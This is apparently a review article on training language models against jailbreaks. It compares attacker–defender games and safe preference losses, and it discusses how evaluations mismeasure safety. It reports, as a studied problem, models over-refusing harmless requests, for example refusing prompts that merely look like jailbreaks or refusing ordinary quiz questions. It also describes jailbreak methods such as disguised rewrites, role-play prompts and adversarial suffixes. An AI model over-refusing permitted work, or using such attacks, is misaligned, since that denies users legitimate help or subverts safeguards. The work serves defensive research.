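In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Paulus and colleagues argue that making AdvGame zero-sum, by flipping the defender's preferences to get the attacker's, would make the attacker's job too easy. An attacker that confused the defender into writing gibberish would win on every seed, because gibberish is both a poor deflection and a poor answer. The defender would then get little practice against real jailbreaks.

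They swap the criteria instead. On a harmful seed, the defender is rewarded for deflecting and the attacker for getting compliance. On a harmless seed, the defender is rewarded for complying and the attacker for getting a deflection. If one rewrite of the school-network question produces gibberish and the other produces half of the break-in advice, the second is now the attacker's preferred rewrite. To succeed, the attacker has to get the defender to treat a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful.

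### The equilibrium argument

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its own. For AdvGame the argument that one exists is short. Let $s$ be the seed and $c$ its class, harmful or harmless. With the usual penalty for leaving the reference model, the defender's ideal answers to a rewrite $x$ follow

$$\pi^*(y \mid c,s,x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}R_{\mathrm{def}}(c,s,x,y)\Big)$$

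This is the same closed form that leads to DPO, and it does not depend on the attacker. The attacker determines which prompts arrive, but the best answer to each prompt stays the same. With $\pi^*$ fixed, the attacker's problem also has a single best solution, and the two solutions form the only equilibrium.

The formula assumes that the defender knows $c$ and $s$, which a real defender does not. Suppose the attacker turns both a harmful and a harmless seed into the same question about switching off a school's content filter for maintenance. The defender can give only one distribution of answers, and the best one maximises the average reward

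$$q(x)\,R_{\mathrm{def}}(\text{harmful},y) + \big(1-q(x)\big)\,R_{\mathrm{def}}(\text{harmless},y)$$

where $q(x)$ is the share of cases in which this question came from a harmful seed. That share depends on the attacker. If it rarely produces such questions from harmless seeds, $q$ is close to 1 and the defender should deflect. So for ambiguous prompts, which are the ones a good attacker looks for, the ideal answer does depend on the attacker after all. The argument also treats every prompt as a separate problem, whereas a neural network's answers to different prompts share the same weights, and it doesn't show that training reaches the equilibrium.

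### Results for Qwen and Llama

The main comparison is with Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The method comes from *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). The HarmBench column uses attacks prepared in advance on other models, and DAN is a collection of human-written role-play jailbreaks. PAIR and GCG searched for attacks on each trained model. The last two columns show how many harmless requests the models answered.

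| Model and training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | PAIR | GCG | Harmless, WildJailbreak | Harmless, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 45.0% | 61.6% | 100% | 82.4% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 37.2% | 23.4% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 7.2% | 25.3% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 25.0% | 58.6% | 49.3% | 42.5% | 42.8% | 98.8% | 84.4% |
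| Self-RedTeam | 14.9% | 11.5% | 32.3% | 23.7% | 25.3% | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| AdvGame | 7.4% | 6.4% | 42.0% | 9.1% | 24.4% | 69.9% | 88.0% |

On Qwen this is a large improvement with a modest downside. AdvGame does no better than Self-RedTeam against GCG, whose suffixes look like gibberish, and Paulus and colleagues deliberately limited their attacker to readable language. Scores on a benchmark of difficult open-ended questions rose for both models, from 55.5 to 61.3 for Qwen and from 33.6 to 41.0 for Llama.

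The results for Llama are less convincing. Role-play jailbreaks still worked 42% of the time, and the model refused almost a third of the WildJailbreak prompts that are structured like jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful. It handled XSTest's harmless questions, which contain alarming words ("kill a Linux process"), better than before, so it seems to have learned to refuse prompts because of their jailbreak format.

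Paulus and colleagues attribute this to their attacker, a Llama model with its safeguards removed, which they used because the safety-trained version refused to write attacks. They think it was too weak to disguise many harmless requests convincingly. In terms of the formula above, prompts that looked like jailbreaks then came mostly from harmful seeds. They suggest adding ready-made harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks to the training data. They had left these out to study the game alone.

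They also tested released versions of two earlier defences, circuit breaking and latent adversarial training, on the closely related Llama-3-8B. Both brought role-play jailbreaks down to 1% or less and matched AdvGame on HarmBench, at 7.3% and 7.0%. But the defended models answered only 48.4% and 68.0% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, and scored about half as well on the difficult open-ended questions. AdvGame's advantage on Llama is therefore mostly in usefulness.

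### Which parts of AdvGame matter?

Paulus and colleagues removed one component at a time on Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows attack success rates.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each answer separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaged weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
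| IPO instead of DPO | 4.7% | 7.8% | 13.0% |
| GRPO instead of DPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |

Training the attacker mattered surprisingly little, even though the paper is about a game between attacker and defender. Holding the attacker fixed, apart from teaching it the required output format, doubled attack success on WildJailbreak but hardly changed it on HarmBench. Changing the judge or dropping the averaged weights did far more damage.

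The averaged weights belong to slow-moving copies of the two models, which write the rewrites and answers used in training. Without them, each model trains on text from its own latest version and may overfit to recent changes. Paulus and colleagues also return the averaged copies as the finished models, so the ablation may partly reflect the ordinary benefit of averaging. (Their update formula, read literally with the stated setting of 0.95, puts 95% of the weight on the newest model, which would be hardly any averaging. They probably meant the reverse.)

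Both versions of the judge score the two answers and turn the scores into a preference pair. The only difference is that the pairwise judge sees both answers at once, while the other scores each one separately. Language models are poor at scoring single answers consistently, and training can exploit the inconsistencies.

This helps interpret the last row. GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, samples several answers, scores each one, and trains the model towards those that beat the group's average. Its instability here doesn't necessarily favour DPO, because DPO with separate scores did no better than GRPO overall, with a lower rate on DAN and a higher one on WildJailbreak. Much of the gap may therefore come from the judge.

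*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to dismiss GRPO. The researchers first trained the attacker alone, so that the defender would not dominate from the start, and then trained both models with GRPO. They also normalised each kind of score separately before adding them, because otherwise the scores that vary least have hardly any influence. The defenders reached competitive safety and stayed useful, but the attacks became steadily less varied during training, and two recent remedies did not help.

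### One model or two?

Self-RedTeam makes the opposite choice in each case. One model alternates between attacking and defending, following role-specific instructions, and reasons privately before writing in either role. A classifier labels whether the answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. The defender receives a fixed reward for a harmless answer and another for refusing if and only if the prompt is harmful, and the attacker receives the negative of each reward. Two other reward terms, which are not zero-sum, encourage the right format and faithful rewriting.

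Because the game is zero-sum, it is possible to prove that the defender answers every prompt safely at a Nash equilibrium. If the defender gave an unsafe answer to some prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's reward at −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, which earns at least zero, so the pair would not be at equilibrium. Liu and colleagues make clear that this result does not guarantee that training finds an equilibrium. "Safe" also means whatever the classifier labels as safe, and a model that refuses everything satisfies the theorem's conclusion too.

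*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the theorem with a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender gives a best answer to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. AdvGame's equilibrium has the same property. In practice, however, a defender trains only on the prompts it receives.

MAGIC trains an attacker model and a defender model with GRPO, freezing each while the other trains. Their safety rewards come from a classifier and are zero-sum. The attacker is first trained on worked examples of rewriting requests, including the reasoning behind each rewrite. The rewards don't include a check that the rewrite keeps the original request's meaning. Whether the defender should refuse depends on the original request, so if the attacker turns a harmful request into a harmless one and the defender helps, the defender is penalized and the attacker is rewarded.

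The third variation comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, and its name is Safety Self-Play. One model plays both roles, and a judge scores each answer from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance). The attacker's reward is $(\text{score}-1)/4$ and the defender's is $(5-\text{score})/4$, so the two always add up to 1. The method also keeps a pool of past failures, containing goals for which the attack failed and prompts that got past the defence. It picks items to replay by the priority

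$$(1-\bar r_i) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}}$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the latest reward on item $i$, $n_i$ is how often training has replayed it, $N$ is the size of the pool and $c$ is $\sqrt 2$. In a pool of 80, an item with a reward of 0.25 has a priority of 3.71 if it is new and 1.69 after nine replays. Once its reward reaches 0.5, it leaves the pool.

| Method | Models | Are the safety rewards zero-sum? | Feedback | Does the attacker disguise harmless requests? |
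|---|---|---|---|---|
| APL | Two | Only at $\alpha = 1$ | Defender's probabilities | No |
| AdvGame | Two | No | Pairwise judge | Yes |
| Self-RedTeam | One | Yes | Classifier labels | Yes |
| MAGIC | Two | Yes | Classifier labels | Yes |
| Safety Self-Play | One | Yes | Score from 1 to 5 | No |

Paulus and colleagues object to sharing weights between attacker and defender, arguing that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Wen and colleagues also object, arguing that opposite goals pull the same weights in conflicting directions. Liu and colleagues reduce this conflict by normalising the rewards separately for each role, a step they found important.

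Safety Self-Play is the only one of these methods tested both with one shared model and with two separate models, and sharing worked better. On Qwen2.5-7B, splitting the model in two raised GCG's success rate from 1.7% to 5.8% and PAIR's from 2.4% to 6.9%. Removing replay instead raised them to 4.7% and 5.5%. AdvGame's lead over Self-RedTeam doesn't show whether sharing is better or worse, because the two methods also differ in their rewards, judges and training algorithms. The Safety Self-Play result doesn't refute the first objection either, since the tests measured how the model answers attacks, not whether a user could get it to write them.

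The methods shouldn't be ranked by their published figures, because papers report different results for the same attack on the same model. PAIR's success rate against the untrained Qwen2.5-7B is 30.5% in the Self-RedTeam paper, about 45% in the AdvGame and MAGIC papers, and 80.4% in the Safety Self-Play paper. AdvGame and MAGIC are the easiest to compare, because their papers report similar WildJailbreak attack success rates for the original model (69.6% and 70.1%) and for Self-RedTeam (41.1% and 44.2%). AdvGame's rate is 8.5% and MAGIC's is 19.8%, though MAGIC answered slightly more of the harmless prompts (96.8% against 94.4%). This suggests that AdvGame may resist these attacks better, but MAGIC's figures come from the same classifier that supplied its training rewards.

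### Does the attacker have to keep learning?

Four of the papers compare a learning attacker with fixed attacks. APL's attack rates are for plain requests, and its harmless questions come from XSTest. The other rows use WildJailbreak for both the attacks and the harmless questions.

| Method and model | Attack success, fixed | Attack success, learning | Harmless answered, fixed | Harmless answered, learning |
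|---|---|---|---|---|
| APL, Mistral-7B | 31.3% | 11.3% | 68.4% | 59.1% |
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5% | 37.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| AdvGame, Qwen2.5-7B | 16.6% | 8.5% | – | – |
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.7% | 19.8% | 91.6% | 96.8% |

Compared with a fixed attacker, an attacker that kept learning made the defender safer in three cases, but in MAGIC it made the defender less safe and more willing to answer harmless prompts. MAGIC's fixed attacker had been trained on thousands of attacks before it was frozen, whereas those in APL and AdvGame had little or no training in attacking. A strong fixed attacker may be enough to make a defender cautious. Further learning may then make the attacker better at disguising harmless requests, which teach the defender when caution is unnecessary.

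Another of MAGIC's ablations fits this explanation. It removed the attacker and trained the defender only on plain prompts. The defender then answered 99.6% of XSTest's harmless questions but only 49.6% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. Like the Llama model in AdvGame, it had apparently learned to treat that style as a sign of harm. Reasoning before answering may also help. Liu and colleagues' Llama model answered 93.6% of such prompts when trained to reason privately and with some supervised data, and 52.8% when trained without the reasoning.

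Some designs give the attacker no incentive to work on harmless requests. In the jailbreak version of *Peer Pressure* (2026), which trains whole populations of attackers and defenders, the attacker earns a reward only when the answer is harmful. It therefore learns nothing from harmless seeds, and training needs a fixed bank of harmless prompts to prevent over-refusal. Safety Self-Play trains on 5,000 harmful goals, and its rewards never penalise a needless refusal. Its Qwen model refused 25.3% of the harmless questions in an over-refusal benchmark, fewer than with four other defences. Wang and colleagues give no figure for the original model, so the effect of the training on over-refusal is unknown.

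Training the defender alongside the attacker can also keep the attacks varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. When both sides learned, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. But the attacks from Bullwinkel and colleagues lost their variety even though the defender was also learning.

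## What does the combination cost, and do the tests measure it properly?

The main drawback is needless refusal, along with some loss of conversation quality, and the usual tests often don't detect either problem. A lower attack success rate may mean that a model recognises harmful requests better, or only that it refuses more requests of every kind.

### How refusing too much can look like safety

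Suppose a model estimates how dangerous each request is and refuses everything above a cutoff. It refuses 80% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones that resemble them. If training only lowers the cutoff, the model might refuse 95% and 25% instead. The attack success rate would fall from 20% to 5%, although the model would separate the two kinds of request no better than before. Detecting this requires a test with both kinds of prompt.

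Developers set the cutoff largely by choosing how many harmless prompts to include in their data and how closely those prompts resemble the harmful ones. Ordinary preference labels obscure this choice because they don't record whether the annotator preferred an answer for being safer or more useful.

### A reward, a cost and a limit

*Safe RLHF* (2023) collects the two judgements separately. Annotators decide which answer is more helpful and, as a separate question, which is less harmful. The first set of labels trains a reward model $r$. The second trains a cost model $c$, whose score is above zero for harmful answers. The language model then learns to solve

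$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

where $d$ is a limit on the average cost. To enforce the limit, training replaces the reward with $r - \lambda(c-d)$ and alternates between updating the model and updating $\lambda$. While the average cost is over the limit, $\lambda$ rises and harm counts for more against helpfulness. Once the cost is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls again. The balance is therefore a number that the developer chooses openly.

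A limit on the average cost allows individual responses to exceed it. Suppose refusing the school-network question has a cost of −2, giving the break-in advice has a cost of 6, and the limit is zero. A model that gave the advice a quarter of the time and refused otherwise would have an average cost of zero, which meets the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit, and proposes a version with a probabilistic guarantee.

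### One loss from two kinds of label

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, forbid harmful answers outright. If every harmful answer has a reward of minus infinity, the ideal model in DPO's derivation gives it zero probability. In the training data, this amounts to a simple rule. A pair stays as it is if the more helpful answer is safe. If that answer is harmful and the other is safe, the two swap places, and if both are harmful, the pair is dropped. The loss is DPO with a margin $m$:

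$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SafeDPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta(x,y_w)-\Delta(x,y_l)\big] - m\,h_l\Big)\Big]$$

Here $h_l$ is 1 if the rejected answer is harmful and 0 if it is safe. In the main experiments $\beta$ was 0.1 and $m$ was 10, so a pair with one harmful answer has a loss of $\log 2$ only when the gap in log-probability changes reaches 100. At a gap of 20, as in the first example of DPO, the pair keeps more than 99.9% of its full weight in the gradient, compared with 12% without the margin. The margin removes the fading that Zhao and colleagues blamed for DPO's weak refusals. *BSO* (2026) calls the margin a heuristic that doesn't follow from the objective. Kim and colleagues prove that it leaves the ideal solution unchanged, but real training never reaches that solution, and a margin of 50 made the model less helpful.

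The results below are for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 27,000 labelled pairs. On the helpfulness scale, the starting model scores 0 and DPO on helpfulness labels scores 10. The first two columns come from reward and cost models, and the last two come from XSTest responses judged by GPT-5.1.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmless answers | Harmless answers, XSTest | Over-refusal, XSTest |
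|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 10.00 | 37.6% | 14.5% | 0% |
| DPO, harmlessness labels | 0.52 | 75.7% | 81.5% | 4.0% |
| DPO, pairs with a harmful winner removed | 9.08 | 49.8% | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.23 | 89.0% | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 4.61 | 96.9% | 100% | 12.4% |

Removing the pairs in which people had preferred a harmful answer did little to reduce harmful answers, while swapping the answers in those pairs and adding the margin nearly eliminated them. The margin accounts for part of this reduction. When Kim and colleagues added it to DPO on harmlessness labels, the share of harmless answers rose from 76.8% to 93.9%. SafeDPO also trained much faster, taking 1,388 seconds against 32,957 for Safe RLHF's reinforcement learning alone.

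Whether SafeDPO's balance is better depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose 1,000 prompts like XSTest's arrive and 10 of them are harmful. At the measured rates, SafeDPO would give no harmful answers and refuse about 123 harmless requests. Safe RLHF would give one or two harmful answers and refuse about 32. SafeDPO is then the better choice only if one harmful answer is worse than about 59 needless refusals. (Ordinary requests sound less dangerous than XSTest's, so both models should refuse fewer of them.)

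Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, use the same two labels but keep the pairs that SafeDPO drops. Let $y_1$ be the more helpful answer and $y_2$ the less helpful one, whether or not they are safe, and let $s$ be 1 for a safe answer and 0 for a harmful one. The loss, BFPO, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BFPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\Delta(x,y_1)-\Delta(x,y_2) - \frac{\tfrac32 s_1 - \tfrac12 s_2 - \alpha}{\tau}\right)^{2}\right]$$

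With the published settings, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.01$, the target for the gap takes four values:

| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Harmful | 100 |
| Safe | Safe | 50 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −50 |
| Harmful | Safe | −100 |

When both answers are safe, this loss is the IPO loss with $\beta = \tau$. When both are harmful, training favours the less useful answer, which is also the aim of honeypots. Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss has the same solution as RLHF with a reward that multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score.

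Mistral-7B was fine-tuned on 30,000 helpfulness comparisons and 30,000 safety comparisons. In AlpacaEval, a judge model compares the tested model's answers to ordinary instructions with a reference model's answers.

| Data and loss | AlpacaEval win rate | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data, DPO | 11.0% | 62.9% |
| Safety data, DPO | 4.3% | 96.9% |
| Both, DPO | 14.7% | 39.7% |
| Both, IPO | 13.2% | 89.8% |
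| Both, BFPO | 13.3% | 95.2% |

Training on the mixed data with plain DPO produced the least safe model. BFPO improves on that model by 55 points, and most of the gain comes from the squared loss, since IPO on the same mixture gains 50. The four targets add the other 5 points without visibly reducing helpfulness. However, AlpacaEval doesn't test for over-refusal, because most of its instructions don't resemble harmful requests.

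### Is there a ceiling on safety and helpfulness together?

In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) look for the cause of the trade-off in the prompts. They sampled 16, 32 or 64 answers to each prompt in a safety dataset. At every sample size, over 30% of the answers got the lowest of five helpfulness scores. Training on pairs from the larger pools didn't help either. When they trained on safety and helpfulness data together, the model gave harmless answers over 99% of the time, but its helpfulness win rate stayed at 53–54%, compared with 68% after training on helpfulness alone.

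Their explanation is that a purely harmful prompt has no answer that scores well on both dimensions, so no amount of sampling can find one. Their method, MORA, changes the prompts:

1. Find prompts to which the model's answers are, on average, unhelpful.
2. Have a language model merge each one with a request that has a complementary purpose, in several versions.
3. Sample answers to each version, and keep the version only if some answers pass the safety check and others fail.
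4. Choose the version $v$ with the largest gap in helpfulness reward between its best safe answer and its worst unsafe one:

$$M(v) = \max_{y\ \text{safe}} r(v,y) - \min_{y\ \text{unsafe}} r(v,y)$$

5. Use those two answers as the preference pair.

The school-network question might become a request to explain what the school's filter does and how to switch it off. A good answer explains the filter but declines to say how to switch it off, so unlike a bare refusal, it can score well on both dimensions.

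On a Llama-3 model trained on both kinds of data, MORA reached 96.5% harmless answers and a helpfulness win rate of 79.1%. The strongest baseline had 94.0% and 70.1%. (Huang and colleagues report a lead of 4.6 points in the average of the two measures, but their own figures give 5.8.)

This is good evidence that mixed requests make useful training data, but weaker evidence for the explanation. In their data-size experiment, Huang and colleagues added up to 5,000 merged prompts to a fixed safety set but had no control that added as many ordinary pairs, so some of the gain may come simply from having more data with helpful answers. The ceiling also depends on what counts as helpful. A judge could rate some answers to purely harmful prompts as helpful if it rewarded kind redirection, but not if it rewarded only doing what the user asked.

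### Adding contrastive and adversarial terms

None of these designs trains against a continuing search for attacks, though all of them could. Safe RLHF generates new answers as it trains, so prompts rewritten by an attacker could be added to its training prompts. The cost model would then need training on answers to those rewritten prompts, or the language model would learn to exploit the cost model's mistakes. Extra bad answers could also be added as negatives to the losses of the reward and cost models.

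SafeDPO already uses labels that mark each answer as safe or harmful, so a contrastive version could compare one safe answer with every harmful answer to the same prompt. Someone would have to decide whether to label a refusal safe or harmful when it still gives away some harmful content. Kim and colleagues show that their swapping rule works with other losses of DPO's general form, and they leave IPO to future work.

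BFPO is the easiest method to combine with an attack. Perturbing the trained model's prompt would turn BFPO into CAPO with four targets instead of one, and BFPO's data would supply the harmless prompts that CAPO lacks. Nobody has yet published a test of this combination.

Zhang and colleagues tried a simple adversarial signal. They gave 9,000 harmful prompts to Zephyr-7B, kept about 1,500 that drew harmful answers, and trained the model on those. The share of harmless answers rose from 62.9% to 88.8% with BFPO and to 74.4% with DPO. But they used the same classifier to select the training prompts and grade the test, so the model may partly have learned what that classifier labels harmless.

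MORA's third step also searches against the current model, but it looks for requests with mixed purposes rather than disguises. The adversarial signal can instead go into the rejected answer. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes ADPO, which uses special "toxic" tokens to generate harmful answers for training. The main safety tests of SafeDPO, BFPO and MORA use fixed sets of prompts, so it is unknown how well any of them resists a determined attacker.

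### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack is a set of prompts prepared in advance, often against a different model. An adaptive attack searches for prompts that break the model being tested, ideally with knowledge of how its defence works.

Almost any retraining can make a fixed attack fail. A GCG suffix is tuned to the old model's gradients and may stop working when the weights change slightly, but a new search against the retrained model might find another that works just as well. Passing a test that reuses old suffixes is therefore weak evidence of how many working suffixes remain.

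Repeating the search on the new model is a better test, but not enough if training used the same kind of attack. R2D2, which trains on GCG suffixes, reduced GCG's success rate to zero in tests by Xhonneux and colleagues, yet PAIR still succeeded 60% of the time. CAPO's Phi-3 model, which had resisted GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, complied 17.5% of the time when 64 examples of compliant answers preceded the harmful request. CAT's Phi-3 model resisted that attack completely but not PAIR, so the choice of attack determines which defence looks better.

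A search can also fail because the defence has made the gradients uninformative, even though the model remains vulnerable. Xhonneux and colleagues checked for this by removing the size limit on their embedding attack. The unlimited attack broke every model, which suggests that the gradients were still informative. They also ran a published attack called "simple adaptive", which broke Phi-3 every time before training and never after CAT or CAPO. But they used its published commands, so the attack was not designed around their defences.

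### Errors by automated judges

The largest recent audit of judges is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 harmful requests. They kept the answers that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful and had people label 6,642 of them. People found only 1,437 of these harmful, about 22%. (The paper attaches the percentages the wrong way round, but its other counts fit this reading.)

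Four other judges then labelled a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, so guessing would be right half the time. The paper gives both 53% and 57% as their average accuracy. The HarmBench judge was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Neither changing the threshold for calling an answer harmful nor averaging several judges solved the problem. The judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

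One judge had already flagged every answer in the sample, so it contained few easy cases, such as plain refusals. The figures therefore don't show that judges are right only half the time in general. For the same reason, the audit can't measure how much harm judges miss. The human labellers counted an answer as harmful if it tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. By that standard, honeypots are harmful, and the four judges that flagged most of them were right to do so.

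Judge errors distort results most for attacks that make many attempts. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake, and evaluations usually count one flagged answer as a success. The researchers corrected success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least. The correction is rough because a request with several flagged answers is more likely to have produced at least one harmful answer. If 30% of flagged answers are harmful and errors are independent, one flagged answer gives a 30% chance of a real success and five give an 83% chance. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged answers per request.

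The judges' errors varied with both the model and the attack, so they could make comparisons between defences unfair. The audit included no specially defended models, but its researchers expect judges to make more errors on defences such as circuit breaking, which can cause a model to produce nonsense.

A judge that resembles the training signal can inflate a method's score. Kim and colleagues graded Safe RLHF with reward and cost models nearly identical to those used to train it, and it scored 10 out of 10 for helpfulness, against 1.3 for SafeDPO. With newer reward and cost models, Safe RLHF scored slightly below SafeDPO.

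Helpfulness scores can partly reflect safety. GPT-4 rated the starting model's answers 4.3 out of 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO's 8.1. Kim and colleagues told five human evaluators to ignore safety when judging helpfulness, and the evaluators called 87% of the starting model's answers helpful but only 50% of SafeDPO's. Most of the disagreement comes from the definition of helpfulness, because GPT-4 tended to mark a harmful answer as unhelpful even when it did exactly what the user asked.

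### The missing chat template

A chat template is the fixed set of markers and role labels placed around a user's message so that a model replies to it. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that earlier evaluations used the template when testing safety but left it out when testing usefulness. Without it, a model tends to continue the text instead of replying, so the usefulness tests may miss a habit of refusing.

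Testing without the template can hide refusals, as R2D2 shows. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, R2D2 scored 61.7% without the template, slightly above ordinary Zephyr's 60.3%. With the template, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions, while ordinary Zephyr refused none. The ARC science tests are even less informative because they compare the probabilities of the listed answers, so the model has no opportunity to refuse.

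The model also tended to refuse commands, whether or not they were harmful. It refused "Tell me a story" but would explain how to build a bomb if the user began with "Could you please". Xhonneux and colleagues therefore wrote their 40 harmless requests in the same grammatical style as the harmful ones. Even so, those requests did not reveal how often a model trained with their own method, CAT, refused harmless questions. CAT's Zephyr model answered 99% of the 40 requests but refused 217 of the MMLU questions. One of the two CAPO models refused no MMLU questions, and the other refused two.

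### Why published results can't be ranked

The reported shares of harmless answers are similar for the three recent designs, at 96.9% for SafeDPO, 95.2% for BFPO and 96.5% for MORA, but they come from different tests. SafeDPO's figure comes from a cost model's scores on held-out prompts from its training dataset. BFPO's comes from the HarmBench classifier on three other prompt sets, one of which, AdvBench, supplies all of MORA's test prompts. The starting models and training data also differ. A gap of a point or two is therefore no evidence that one design is safer than another. Even a gap of twenty points might be weak evidence, because papers report different success rates for the PAIR attack on the same untrained model.

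Comparisons within one paper avoid most of these problems, but many use too few test requests. With 40 harmful requests and success rates around 20%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two models is about 18 percentage points, assuming their results are independent. With 400 requests, it is between 5 and 6 points.

### A minimum fair test

A fair test would start from one model and one pool of data and train at least four versions, one with all three signals and three that each lack one. Each missing signal must be replaced, or the versions will also differ in how much training they get. Supervised training on the preferred answers can replace the preference loss, randomly chosen bad answers can replace the hard negatives, and plain requests can replace the adversarial ones. These four versions can show what each signal adds to the other two. Measuring how the signals work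 alone or in pairs would take four more versions.

The testers would then search for attacks on each version separately, with the same number of attempts and at least one kind of attack that no version had trained on. They would also need harmless prompts that copy the grammar and the jailbreak style of the harmful ones. XSTest alone isn't enough, since AdvGame's Llama model did well on it but still refused almost a third of harmless prompts in a jailbreak style. People should check some of the answers that the judge passed as well as some that it flagged. The testers should report results separately for different groups of annotators, because a pooled average can hide that a model follows one group's idea of harm and refuses what another group considers ordinary.

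Three published studies come closest to testing the combination properly. Xhonneux and colleagues isolated the adversarial signal by training the same models with and without the perturbation, but they made that comparison only under GCG attacks and didn't vary the negatives. Paulus and colleagues removed parts of AdvGame one at a time, searched for attacks on each main model and tested harmless prompts written in a jailbreak style. They changed the form of the feedback but never removed it. The honeypot study by Simko, Pandey and colleagues added a preference term to a defence in the hidden layers and changed nothing else in the method. It used an adaptive attacker and human raters, but its models weren't trained against attacks. None of the three studies reports results by annotator group.

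## Whose preferences win when added pairs change what is compared?

Adding a third answer to the comparisons can make a model trained on pooled preferences switch from one group's favourite answer to another's, even if nobody's preferences change. Under idealised conditions, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score depends on which other answers are in the comparisons, so adding negatives can change the ranking.

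### Why Bradley–Terry training ranks by Borda score

Take one prompt whose answers people disagree about. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$, and let $\rho$ be the candidate distribution, from which both answers in each comparison come independently. The Borda score of an answer is its chance of beating a random candidate:

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\rho}\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

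(An answer drawn against itself counts as half a win.) With unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z\sim\rho}\big[P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big]$$

Suppose every answer has a reward of its own that training can set freely. Differentiating with respect to one of these rewards gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)} = \rho(y)\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\rho}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) - P(y\succ z)\big]$$

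At the minimum this is zero for every answer, so

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\rho}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big]$$

The fitted rewards therefore predict each answer's average win rate correctly, even if they get individual contests wrong. Let $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\rho}[\sigma(t-r(z))]$. This function is strictly increasing and the same for every answer, and $B(y) = f(r(y))$. So one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

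Halpern and colleagues trace the win-rate identity to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the ranking result for reward learning from people who disagree. Developers rarely choose the Borda rule on purpose. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that preference training applies it even when designers intend to stay neutral about how to combine opinions.

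The proof requires rewards that can vary freely, enough data to know the true shares, and comparisons drawn independently from one distribution. Comparing all pairs equally often satisfies the last condition. The loss must also reach its minimum at finite rewards, which it doesn't if, for example, one answer wins every comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on squared rewards to prevent this. When all pairs are equally common, the penalty adds a multiple of $r(y)$ to the right-hand side of the identity. That side still rises with $r(y)$, so the ranking does not change.

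DPO inherits the result in a modified form. If nothing restricts the model's probabilities, its implicit rewards can differ by any amount, just as free rewards can. The minimum is therefore the same, and

$$B(y) > B(y') \iff \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} > \frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}$$

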